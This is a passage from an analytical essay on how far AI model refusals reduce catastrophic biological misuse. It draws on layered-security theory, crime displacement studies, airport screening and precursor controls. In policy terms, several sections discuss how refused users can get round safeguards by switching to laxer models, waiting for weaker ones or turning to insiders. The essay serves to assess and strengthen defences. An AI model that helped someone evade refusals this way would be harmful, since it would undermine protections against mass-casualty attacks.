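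An added part can bring down the whole system. Sagan calls this a common-mode error, "a fault that causes all the components to fail". Downer illustrates it with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power.

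An insider among the guards can make several barriers fail at once, as an explosion can. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Refusals create a milder version of this problem. The stricter they are, the more professionals need vetted access to a less restricted model, and each of those professionals could misuse it or be pressured into misusing it. Bunn and Sagan caution that background checks often miss warning signs and cannot rule out coercion.

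Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose apparently upside-down switches got past reviews by more than 100 people. Another example preceded the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in which an army officer killed 13 people. Two offices of a federal counterterrorism task force knew of the officer's emails to a suspected terrorist, but Bunn and Sagan report that neither was monitoring them, as each thought the other was.

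The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Norman's everyday example is drivers who go faster when they wear seat belts.

There is no public evidence that DNA suppliers check orders less carefully because AI companies refuse dangerous requests, or that AI companies relax because suppliers screen. The chief executives who asked Congress for mandatory screening were, at least in public, pushing for stronger safeguards. Overcompensation is easier to find. Anthropic's broad biology filter let the company release Fable 5, a more capable model, sooner than it otherwise would have. That may have been a reasonable trade, but some of the filter's protection offset a risk that the earlier release created.

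How much these effects matter is uncertain. In *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a computer simulation of a guarded site supported two of the three hypotheses. With common-mode errors, adding guards could reduce security. Shirking alone only made the guards less efficient, but it worsened the damage from common-mode errors. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the site with little margin for other failures.

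Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had measured how strong the effects were, and that the conclusion depended on the model. In one of Sagan's illustrations, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six provides no protection. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the force never collapses. With a reduction of 5%, protection quickly approaches 100%. Extra guards can also make each other more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger force may stand its ground. A larger force can also assign two people to sensitive tasks.

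Bunn's reply is persuasive about the numbers, and Sagan's warning was not advice against adding guards. For refusals, Sagan's argument is a good reason to watch for complacency and to expect less protection from an extra layer than its test results suggest, but a weak reason to think the layer does net harm.

Bunn recommends mock attacks to get better evidence, though guards who know about a test are unlikely to shirk during it. Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee earned top marks for years in exercises whose targets their managers had revealed up to three weeks in advance. In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences there and reached the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking.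 Teams that review flagged AI conversations or DNA orders could also become less attentive if most of what they review is harmless.

### Separate organisations and different signals

Engineers can partly guard against shared failures by making backups different from one another. Downer describes two ways to do this. Separate teams can build parts that do the same job by different designs, or the parts can rely on different inputs, as when a ship's navigators compare a satellite position with bearings on landmarks. Experiments suggest that different designs are safer than identical copies, though less safe than fully independent parts would be. Different parts can still fail together because engineers with similar training tend to make similar choices, and the same storm can disturb every instrument.

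The barriers to misuse already have much of this variety. An AI company examines a conversation, a DNA supplier examines an order and the customer's identity, and police may hear from a worried colleague. These organisations have different staff, rules and information, so a mistake in the AI company's classifier should not affect the other checks. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise argues that layered protection for AI will need controls outside the model, including on the materials needed for an attack.

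According to Dung and Mai, a technique that fails more often can be the better one to add if it fails on different occasions from the techniques already in use. Suppose that refusals miss 10% of dangerous projects. A second AI filter misses only 5% overall, but it misses 40% of those that refusals missed, so 4% of all dangerous projects get past both. A DNA check misses 20%, four times as many as the filter, but it is equally likely to miss a project whether or not refusals caught it, so only 2% get past both refusals and the check.

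Variety does less to reduce the advantage of able people, because a well-resourced group may deal easily with every organisation it meets. The best complement to refusals would be a barrier that is harder for strong actors than for weak ones. Detection might be one, since a large project involves more people, purchases and premises that someone could notice. In the original two-group example, a detection barrier that weak actors pass 90% of the time and strong actors only 30% would cut successes from 8.2 to 2.5, even though actors would pass it 89% of the time on average. States would be the hardest to stop this way, because they control the police who might otherwise investigate.

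## Displacement: whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

People who calculate what a barrier prevents usually assume that anyone it stops will not do harm another way. An old objection to crime prevention is that this assumption is false, because burglars who find better locks on one street will go to the next. By the same reasoning, someone refused by an AI model will get help elsewhere or choose another kind of attack, so the refusal protects nobody.

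Criminologists use the term displacement for blocked offenders going elsewhere. Displacement would be inevitable if offenders were bound to commit a certain amount of crime whatever the circumstances. The criminologist Nick Tilley counters this view by asking whether crime would rise if everyone removed every security measure. Almost anyone would say yes, and if removing security raises crime, adding it can lower crime. This is a good argument against the claim that all crime moves elsewhere, but it doesn't help us estimate how much does.

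### Six kinds of displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists five things an offender can change to keep offending: the time, the place, the target, the method and the type of crime. It treats the arrival of a new offender separately, while CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, counts it as a sixth kind of displacement. Most of the examples of ordinary crime in the table come from CREST's review of the evidence.

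| What changes | Example from ordinary crime | Counterpart for AI refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Crime moves to streets near a patrolled area | Asking a different AI model |
| Time | Offenders wait for patrols they think are temporary | Waiting for a later model or weaker safeguards |
| Target | Burglars turn from marked homes to businesses | Choosing victims who are easier to harm |
| Method | Burglars use the front of a house when gates block the back | Turning from AI to books or a human expert |
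| Type of crime | Vehicle theft rises after homes get security devices | Planning a conventional attack instead |
| Offender | Port employees in Rotterdam start helping cocaine traffickers after security improves | An insider takes over from an outsider |

Some of these moves leave the attack unchanged. A person who turns to another model or to a textbook must still pass the other barriers, and the probability of passing the step that refusals protect already includes such moves. Someone who plans a conventional attack instead no longer faces that chain of barriers, so an analyst has to count the resulting harm separately and subtract it from the harm the refusal prevented.

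### The reviews of ordinary crime

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, by Guerette and Bowers (2009), is the best-known review and covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which yielded 574 observations of possible side effects. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Diffusion means that crime also falls beyond the places, targets or methods a measure was aimed at.

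The rate varied by type of displacement. Evaluators found displacement to another place in 23% of the observations where they looked for it, to another target in 33%, and to another time in 36%. But they looked for a change of target in only 14% of all observations, and for a change of time in only 5%. They may have checked for these two types mainly where they already suspected them, which would inflate the figures. They may also have missed many cases because they seldom looked.

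Police operations produce similar results. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covers 44 eligible studies, 16 of which had enough data to pool statistically in a meta-analysis. On average, crime and disorder fell significantly in the areas the police targeted. Any increases nearby were not statistically significant, and diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement.

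Studies of small areas could miss displacement if offenders travel beyond the area studied, so researchers have also examined measures covering medium-sized and large areas. Across 43 quasi-experimental studies, which compare areas without assigning the measure at random, displacement was uncommon and diffusion somewhat more likely. A meta-analysis of 20 of these studies found no significant overall evidence of either.

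CREST reports displacement more often than Guerette and Bowers do, probably partly because it counts differently. Of 69 studies published up to March 2021 that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55%) found some sign of it. But 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure diffusion found that too. If a study checks for several kinds of displacement and finds one, CREST counts the whole study as positive, while the older review would count one positive observation and several negative ones. Neither review's percentage measures how much crime moved.

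The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that a measure tends to displace less crime than it prevents.

Bennett and Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did when something prevented a burglary, and only 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Offenders also know some neighbourhoods much better than others, and moving to an unfamiliar one takes effort and brings risks they cannot judge.

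### Why partial displacement still leaves a gain

To find the net effect of a measure, researchers compare three areas: the one that received it, a nearby area to which crime might move, and a similar area far enough away to be unaffected. Let *T*, *N* and *C* be the number of crimes in the treated, nearby and comparison areas, with 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after. The number of crimes prevented, after allowing for displacement, is

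(*T*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀ − *T*₁) + (*N*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀ − *N*₁)

The ratio *C*₁/*C*₀ is the change that would have happened anyway. The first bracket is the direct effect of the measure. The second is negative if crime moved to the nearby area and positive if benefits spread there. With invented figures:

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected after, without the measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
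| Treated | 200 | 120 | 220 | 100 fewer |
| Nearby | 150 | 185 | 165 | 20 more |
| Comparison | 400 | 440 | – | – |

The measure prevented 100 crimes and displaced 20, for a net reduction of 80. Without the comparison area, an analyst would see 35 more crimes nearby and attribute them all to displacement, although 15 came from a general rise in crime.

Researchers often express the result as a weighted displacement quotient, which divides the change in the nearby area by the change in the treated area, each measured relative to the comparison area. Here it is −0.2, so displacement cancelled a fifth of the direct effect. At −1 it would cancel all of it, and below −1 the intervention would do more harm than good. Guerette and Bowers could assess the overall outcome in 13 studies. When crime moved to another place, the increase there tended to be smaller than the direct effect.

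Most evaluations look for displacement only in the area immediately around the treated one, and often for a short time, so they could miss offenders who move far away or adapt slowly. The calculation also counts every crime equally, so a hundred additional pickpocketings would cancel out a hundred prevented burglaries, although most people would consider that trade an improvement.

### Restricting the means of suicide

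Most of these studies concern crimes such as burglary, which an offender can often abandon with little loss. Suicide prevention is a harder test, because the wish to act can be very strong. Researchers have long examined whether people switch to other means of suicide when governments restrict access to some.

In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), Steeg, Ledden and colleagues combined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies. They conclude that several kinds of restriction are effective, but that the evidence on substitution varies by type of restriction and by country.

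Studies in 13 countries allowed a comparison of suicide rates before and after one restriction. Deaths by the restricted means fell in every country. Deaths by other means rose by 24% to 66% in eight countries, fell in two and did not change in three. For a different restriction, the higher-quality studies in a recent review reported that the overall suicide rate fell by 7% to 45%. The overall rate counts deaths by every means, so if the restriction caused the fall, substitution cannot have cancelled out the benefit.

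That condition is uncertain, because nearly all the studies are observational and other social changes affect suicide rates too. In the eight countries where other deaths rose, some of the rise might likewise have happened without the restriction. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, often because of weaknesses such as the lack of a preregistered protocol.

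The findings are still hard to reconcile with the idea that strongly motivated people always switch to another method. They are less informative about planned violence. A suicidal crisis may pass quickly, so even a short delay can save a life, but someone planning a mass attack may remain intent on it for months. Righetti's estimates of persistence suggest that delay can also reduce the number of attackers, though it probably has to be much longer.

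### Terrorists and the metal detector

Terrorism is closer to catastrophic misuse, and its most studied case is the introduction of metal detectors at American airports in January 1973. In Dugan, LaFree and Piquero's data, attempted hijackings of flights from American airports fell from 39 in 1969 to two in 1973. Eleven American hijackings took place between 1973 and 1976. The economist William Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without mandatory screening if hijackers' chances of being caught had stayed the same.

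*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined whether security measures against one type of attack changed the frequency of others. It used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which each type of attack could affect the others. Airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. When the United States fortified its embassies, attackers took over fewer buildings, but assassinations rose in the long run.

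The same analysis found that some types of attack rise and fall together. Incidents involving diplomats declined along with hijackings after the detectors were introduced, which looks more like diffusion than displacement. A measure against one kind of attack can therefore reduce a second kind while increasing a third.

Hijacking and kidnapping are plausible substitutes because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity. But a substitute that serves terrorists equally well may do more harm to others. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that airport metal detectors seem to have raised casualties, since terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. It also reports that hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after some hijackers found ways around the detectors,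 and concludes that governments must keep updating such barriers.

A meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime programmes, security reduced hijackings by about 6 per unit of time and increased other attacks by about 6.8. The combined effect was not statistically significant. These figures are the strongest support for the displacement objection, because the increase fully offsets the decrease. However, four of the five studies used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so they are weaker evidence than five separate studies would be. The figures also count a hijacking and a bombing equally.

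### Who stopped hijacking

The overall fall in hijackings may hide a difference between terrorists and other hijackers. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed the two groups separately. They studied 826 attempts between 1947 and 1985, when many hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and estimated how long it took for the next attempt to occur. They treated three measures from early 1973 as a package because all three came within about a month, too close together to separate their effects: the detectors, police at passenger checkpoints, and an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers.

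After the package, the rate of new hijacking attempts by non-terrorists was about 63% lower, other things being equal. The rate for terrorists was about 47% lower, but that drop was not statistically significant, and Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. This has sometimes led people to believe that such barriers don't work on determined people.

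The data do not support so strong a reading, because they are consistent with terrorists having responded just as much as everyone else, or not at all. There were only 123 attempts by terrorists, compared with 700 by others. A 95% interval calculated from the published estimate runs from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between terrorists and non-terrorists was also well short of statistical significance, and Dugan and colleagues describe the support for it as weak.

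The study also raises a doubt about the evidence for substitution. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's count of hijackings includes American flights that asylum seekers diverted to Cuba. Such hijackers had no obvious reason to kidnap a diplomat when airport security improved. If they accounted for much of the fall in hijackings, they can't also account for the rise in kidnappings and assassinations, and part of the apparent switch may have been two separate trends. But Dugan and colleagues did not test whether hijackers turned to other kinds of attack, so their study does not show how much switching there was.

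One way to reduce this problem is to follow only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. Researchers who did this with the Global Terrorism Database found a complicated mix of displacement and diffusion across methods, targets and weapons.

Other counterterrorism research is more favourable to barriers. In *Unstoppable?*, Hsu (2011) used the same database to examine three measures that reduced opportunities for terrorism, and found that they worked and in most cases caused no displacement. Perry studied the barrier Israel built in the West Bank and found fewer suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths, with little apparent displacement. In some places, though, attackers turned to more opportunistic violence that needed less planning.

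Displacement therefore looks like a more serious problem for counterterrorism than for burglary prevention, but it isn't inevitable. How much occurs seems to depend on whether attackers have another method that serves the same purpose.

### Does the evidence apply to catastrophic misuse?

The reviews of ordinary crime depend on conditions that catastrophic misuse mostly lacks, the most basic of which is frequency. A city may have hundreds of burglaries a year, enough to see whether they moved. Even hijackings became too rare in the United States after 1986 for useful tests of particular measures, according to Dugan and colleagues. Catastrophic biological attacks are far rarer. On Righetti's central estimate of 0.15% a year, the chance of a century without one is about 86%. If refusals halved the annual risk, that chance would be about 93%. A century without an attack would therefore be almost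 no evidence that refusals worked, and even less evidence about displacement.

There is also no comparison area, because the strongest models are available in many countries at once and a developer usually changes its safeguards for all general users together. A company that bans an account sees the activity stop, but cannot tell whether the person gave up or moved to a competitor. Nobody has the outcome data needed to calculate a net effect for refusals. The 26% in Guerette and Bowers' review is not an estimate of how many refused users go elsewhere.

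Theories of displacement predict that blocked offenders are more likely to go elsewhere if they are highly motivated, have suitable alternatives, and know how to exploit them. People planning mass murder are presumably highly motivated more often than burglars are. States and organised groups may meet all three conditions, so a refusal is likely to redirect them rather than stop them. A novice may be just as determined but know far less about the alternatives. The finding that many offenders give up is therefore more likely to hold for novices than for capable groups, though nobody has tested this for biological or chemical weapons.

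Criminologists have studied displacement between places more than any other type, but it is also the type that least resembles its AI counterpart. A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood spends time and faces unfamiliar risks, whereas a user can open another AI model in a minute and use it in much the same way. Low displacement between streets is therefore poor evidence that users will not move between models. If they do move, how much a refusal still achieves depends on what other models will provide, which cannot be learned from burglary research.

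A change of method is a better comparison when the alternative requires real work. Someone who goes back to textbooks and trial and error faces weeks or months of extra effort, and a human expert may turn them away or report them. Extra effort discouraged many of the offenders in the crime studies. The history of controls on dangerous materials may be an even closer guide, because it also involves organised and determined people.

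CREST says that researchers know far less about changes of target, method, crime type and offender than about changes of place, and that this matters especially for terrorism. The gap is even more serious for AI refusals, because the best evidence covers displacement that depends on physical distance, while the other kinds would determine how an attacker responded to a refusal.

Refusals have one advantage over measures against burglary, because a burglar can choose among thousands of similar houses, but very few acts could kill as many people as a successful biological attack. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, use the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. Two crimes are likely substitutes if these properties are similar for the offender, as hijacking and kidnapping were for someone who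 wanted hostages. A shooting or a bombing is a poor substitute for someone who specifically wants to cause an epidemic, but it may be good enough for someone who wants revenge or publicity.

The criminological evidence is therefore good reason to reject the claim that blocked offenders always go elsewhere, but it can't reliably be used to estimate how many refused users would. That estimate has to be based on the alternatives each type of actor has and how much harm each alternative could do.

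### A lesser attack or an equal one

Displacement can be a gain if the new act is less harmful than the one it replaces. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this benign displacement. If a refusal leads someone to abandon a biological weapon and commit a conventional attack instead, people may still die, but probably far fewer than a successful biological attack would have killed.

The comparison must allow for how likely each attack is to succeed. Suppose a person who gets the model's help has a chance *p* of carrying out an attack that kills *H* people. If refused, the person switches to an alternative with probability *d*, and the alternative has a chance *p*′ of killing *H*′ people. A person who doesn't switch does no harm. The expected number of lives saved by the refusal is then

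*pH* − *d* × *p*′*H*′

The table gives three cases with invented numbers. In each, the person has an 80% chance of switching.

| Case | Expected deaths with the model's help | Alternative after a refusal | Expected deaths after a refusal | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable person, lesser attack | 0.1% × 100,000 = 100 | 50% chance of 10 deaths | 4 | 96 |
| Capable person, equal attack with help from elsewhere | 0.1% × 100,000 = 100 | 0.05% chance of 100,000 deaths | 40 | 60 |
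| Person with almost no chance, lesser attack | 0.001% × 100,000 = 1 | 50% chance of 10 deaths | 4 | −3 |

In the first case, the refusal keeps nearly all its benefit, even though most refused people go on to commit violence. The benefit is much smaller in the second case because the person continues towards an equally harmful attack. The refusal still saves lives because the other source of help is only half as good. If that source were just as good, the refusal would save only 20 expected lives, all from the one in five refused people who give up.

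In the third case, someone with almost no chance of making a biological weapon may do less harm by trying and failing than by turning to an easier kind of attack. The metal detectors may have had this effect, since the attacks that replaced hijackings caused more casualties. The possible loss is small compared with the gain in the first case, and the calculation probably exaggerates it, because a person who fails with one weapon may turn to another anyway. But it is a reason not to count every abandoned attempt as a success.

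Harm can also move to a target that the defender values more. In *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, Morral and Jackson (2009) call this risk transfer and warn that successful deterrence can increase the danger to other targets, including highly valued ones. For AI refusals, the most worrying transfer would be to another weapon capable of comparable harm. Few such weapons exist, and each has its own barriers of skill, materials and detection. Someone who is refused but still wants to cause harm on the original scale would therefore often find it easier to continue the same project and look for the missing help elsewhere.

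## Precursor controls: a record of chokepoints under pressure

A drug maker who loses access to an ingredient can give up or look for another way to finish the project, much like a person whom an AI model has refused. Governments have restricted the ingredients of illegal drugs, called precursors, since the late 1980s. Researchers have tracked how drug prices, purity, arrests and hospital admissions changed afterward, so this is probably the best-measured case of a chokepoint where the people it blocks adapt.

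The chokepoint exists because some precursors are hard to make. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, 2013) explain that the key ingredients of methamphetamine come from complex, large-scale industrial processes, so production is concentrated. Precursors also have lawful uses, so a regulator has to hinder drug makers without cutting off everyone else. AI companies have the same difficulty when they try to refuse help with biological weapons without turning away biologists doing legitimate work.

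### Thirty-seven attempts to cut off supply

Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. The effective ones reduced supply, drug use or related harm for periods ranging from a few months to seven years. The reviewers found no evidence that users switched to other drugs.

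| Type of intervention | Number studied | Number effective |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Rules on retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a company that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 |

Controls worked more often near the top of the supply chain, where there are fewer sellers to watch. Two closures are too few to generalise from, and researchers may have chosen to study them because their effects were so visible.

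Some of the successes were also narrow. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted retail purchases of products containing methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimate that the laws cut the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. They found no change in consumption, which suggests that people bought methamphetamine made elsewhere. A regulator who counted only closed laboratories would have called the laws a clear success, and an AI developer who counts only refused requests might make the same mistake.

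Nearly all the studies compare trends before and after a measure, so other events could explain some of the changes. Giommoni and colleagues rated this risk as high in seven of the 26. Twenty studies come from the United States, and 23 concern methamphetamine.

### Why most of them failed

Some rules covered chemicals that drug producers were not using. A 2005 American rule had no measurable effect on the heroin market, apparently for this reason. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that it may still have prevented producers from switching to those chemicals later, which is possible but hard to test. A refusal to share harmless biology has the same weakness, because it burdens legitimate users without hindering an attacker.

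Other rules, such as retail limits, affected only small producers. Large producers did not buy their ingredients in shops, so most of the supply remained intact. In the Czech Republic, tighter rules reduced neither arrests nor poisonings, and *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* describes a growing role for organised crime. Rules that mainly hinder small producers may leave the market to more capable ones.

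The remaining failures occurred because suppliers found new sources or moved production. Freylejer and Orr, whose work the review includes, estimate that American controls more than doubled the domestic cost of making methamphetamine, but that imports offset 62% to 83% of the effect on its price. The controls still left the price higher than it would otherwise have been, but by much less than an analyst who ignored imports would have predicted.

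The effects of precursor controls seem to have lasted longer when producers could not easily adapt. Methamphetamine markets usually recovered within two years, while some effects on heroin and cocaine markets lasted longer. Giommoni and colleagues think this is because methamphetamine producers can more easily change ingredients or relocate.

The longest-lasting effect, on cocaine, is the most disputed. After a 2006 US rule, cocaine use fell by about a third and stayed low for years. *Uncle Sam's Cocaine Nosedive* (2016) suggests that the rule may have been only one of several causes that reinforced each other, and calls the matter "very much an open question". Giommoni and colleagues propose checking whether other importing countries saw a similar fall, as they should have if the rule disrupted cocaine production itself. Until someone does this, the apparent seven-year effect is a doubtful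 guide to how long a chokepoint can hold.

### The 1995 disruption

The most dramatic case began in mid-1995, when American authorities closed a company that was diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but they found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

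The market then recovered. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests approached their earlier levels within 18 months. Admissions were still far below their earlier level when the price recovered, so the price alone would have understated how long the effect lasted.

The closure did considerable good even though its effect didn't last. By a rough calculation, if admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the closure prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months.

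Dobkin and colleagues rank the disruption among the largest and most abrupt in any developed country in 40 years, and warn that its effects may be a poor guide to those of the smaller measures governments usually consider. A modest shortage may mainly affect the least committed users. By analogy, a refusal that is a minor nuisance may deter only people who were never likely to attempt an attack.

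### Producers keep adapting

The US government passed four laws on methamphetamine precursors between 1988 and 2000. According to Dobkin and colleagues, producers responded to each by switching to sources the law had left unregulated.

*Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the 2026 *World Drug Report* from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of its precursors fell by 85% and the number of dismantled laboratories by 94%. UNODC attributes the divergence to larger production sites, moves to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of a laboratory. Traffickers also changed ingredients as the rules changed, and in some countries they seem to have gone back to older ones when some newer ones came under international control.

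Producers can also change the product. UNODC says they keep devising new synthetic drugs to get around regulations (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘Unprecedented spike’ in new synthetic drugs*, 2026). As a result, a list of banned items is out of date almost as soon as a government publishes it.

Recent events may be more encouraging. None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. American deaths from it began to fall sharply in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov and colleagues suggest that a major disruption in the trade caused the decline, possibly because of a foreign government's actions. Deaths also fell in Canada, despite its different drug policies.

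*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. If purity determined deaths, the two should have risen and then fallen together, but between July 2022 and September 2023 the national purity estimate doubled while fentanyl deaths fell in three of the country's four regions, by 45% in the Midwest. Consumer sentiment and inflation have no direct connection with overdoses, yet in a simple correlation they tracked deaths more closely than purity did. The purity estimates are also unreliable because police sampling changed during the period. The findings do not rule out a supply disruption, but they make it hard to attribute the whole decline in deaths to one.

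Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reported a further 12% drop in all overdose deaths in November 2026. A disruption this long would be unusual, so the continuing fall is either evidence of an exceptionally durable chokepoint or another reason to look for different causes.

### Explosives and the case for imperfect controls

Controls on the ingredients of homemade explosives are closer to catastrophic misuse than drug precursor controls are, because a bomber wants to cause harm, not sell a product. The evidence on them is thinner, however. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies examined whether to tighten the explosives controls.

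The National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018) recounts that when the authorities in Northern Ireland controlled chemicals one at a time, the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and kept causing as much damage. The study committee concluded that controlling a single chemical could not adequately reduce the threat. It added that even if governments eliminated homemade bombs, terrorists could turn to knives, guns or vehicles.

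It still recommended controls, favouring strategies that cover many chemicals together and focus on the part of the supply chain with the least oversight. Early evidence from the European Union suggested that bans, licences and registries had reduced the quantity of these chemicals on the market and made suspicious incidents easier for authorities to investigate, while placing some burden on industry and ordinary users. A control can be useful even when it stops nobody directly, because a refused sale or an odd purchase gives investigators a lead. Monitoring turns AI refusals into leads too, provided that someone reviews the flagged accounts.

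In the National Academies' *Assessing Possible Control Strategies* (2018), the committee compared a ban, a licence and a registry of purchases for private buyers, and found none that was best in every respect. It could rank them by how far each would restrict access, but not by how many deaths each would prevent. The rankings left out the possibility that terrorists would switch to another method, because nobody knew how much difficulty would make them switch or whether the new method would be more or less dangerous. The committee's case for controls therefore rests on reasoned judgement rather than measured results.

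In one of its smaller decisions, the committee left warning labels out of its proposals because of concerns that they could show buyers what a product was capable of. An AI refusal that explains in detail why a question is dangerous could have the same effect.

### Temporary protection

The drug record supports the view that a barrier can be worth having even if opponents eventually get past it. In Driscoll's *Study* (2026), a University of Maryland account of the fentanyl research, Vangelov argues that tens of thousands of people are alive because of the disruption, even if producers later find new supplies. The number depends on the disputed explanation for the fall in deaths, but the reasoning would hold even if that explanation were wrong.

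It applies less neatly to refusals, because an attack that a refusal prevents this year may simply happen later. When a shortage prevents an overdose, the gain is clear, because the person may recover or get treatment. Suppose refusals halved Righetti's estimated risk of 0.15% a year for two years and then stopped working. They would lower the total risk by about 0.15 percentage points, a full year's risk, but only if the people they stopped did not resume afterwards.

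Righetti's work on persistence suggests that many would not, if the delay were long enough. Delay is also more valuable when other barriers are about to strengthen. The new American rules on DNA orders take full effect in October 2027, so refusals that held until then would provide protection before the rules do. But if automated laboratories meanwhile became cheap and easy to use, a person who waited might face fewer obstacles than before.

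### Coverage and strictness

Strict rules in one place did little when producers could buy precursors elsewhere. Giommoni and colleagues therefore recommend that governments coordinate their controls. This implies that strengthening the weakest safeguards in the AI industry may prevent more harm than perfecting the strongest.

Suppose that two companies offer equally capable models. One model refuses dangerous requests 90% of the time and the other 50%, independently of each other. A person who makes a dangerous request once to each model has a 55% chance of getting help from at least one.

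| Change | Refusal rates | Chance of getting help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% and 50% | 55% |
| Stricter company improves | 99% and 50% | 50.5% |
| Laxer company improves | 90% and 90% | 19% |

The stricter company could eliminate nine-tenths of its own failures and hardly affect the result if the two models are equally useful. But if only its model could provide the dangerous help, its refusal rate would be the only one that mattered. The 1995 closure similarly worked because a single company was evidently supplying so much of the market that producers could not replace it quickly. Strictness at one supplier therefore matters most when that supplier is well ahead of the others, and matters less as they catch up.

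### Keeping controls up to date

The National Academies committee wrote that restricting access may help as terrorists change tactics, "but only if policy can change, too". The history of methamphetamine laws supports this, since years passed between one law and the next while producers adapted.

AI companies can act much faster. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter without waiting for a legislature, and OpenAI corrected weak refusals that SecureBio had found before release. But acting quickly helps little if a company does not know what to change. Drug regulators can observe prices, purity and seizures, but still struggle to explain a fall in deaths. AI developers cannot see what people do after a refusal, so they have to rely mostly on testers who try to defeat their safeguards. These tests show whether a safeguard can fail, but not whether attackers are getting past it.

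Revising controls also carries a risk. Some traffickers have returned to older ingredients, which suggests that an old control can matter again after opponents seem to have moved on. A developer that retrains its refusals to deal with new tactics should keep testing them against the old ones.

### A market and a single plot

A drug market has many sellers who work for profit, repeat the same process and have the means to experiment. When one finds a way round a control, others can copy it. Plots to cause mass harm are rare, earn nothing and may get only one serious attempt. The plotters have less money and practice to help them adapt, so refusals might stay effective against them for longer than precursor controls did against traffickers. States are an exception because they have the resources and time to adapt.

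Replacement is also less of a problem for attacks than for drugs. If police close a small drug laboratory, its customers still want the drug, and a larger producer can sell to them. Nobody is waiting to buy the attack that a refused novice would have carried out, so stopping the novice doesn't give someone more capable a reason to step in. A barrier that stops only small operators can therefore prevent attacks even if it would fail completely in a drug market, as long as small operators have a real chance of carrying out an attack successfully.

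Other differences make refusals look weaker. Halving hospital admissions is a success by almost any standard, but halving the chance of a catastrophe may leave more risk than a society would accept. Drug makers also use up their ingredients, so they must buy more for every batch, and each purchase is another chance to stop them. But a person who gets a dangerous answer once can keep it and pass it on, even if the model's refusals later improve. Refusals provide repeated chances to stop an attacker only to the extent that the attacker needs new help at each stage, as OpenAI supposes.

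## Diffusion of benefits: protection beyond the guarded model

Controls on drug precursors often achieved less than hoped because producers found another source. But a control can also reduce crime that it does not cover, an effect called diffusion of benefits. If AI safeguards worked this way, one company's safeguards would make people less likely to seek dangerous help from any company.

### Deterrence and discouragement

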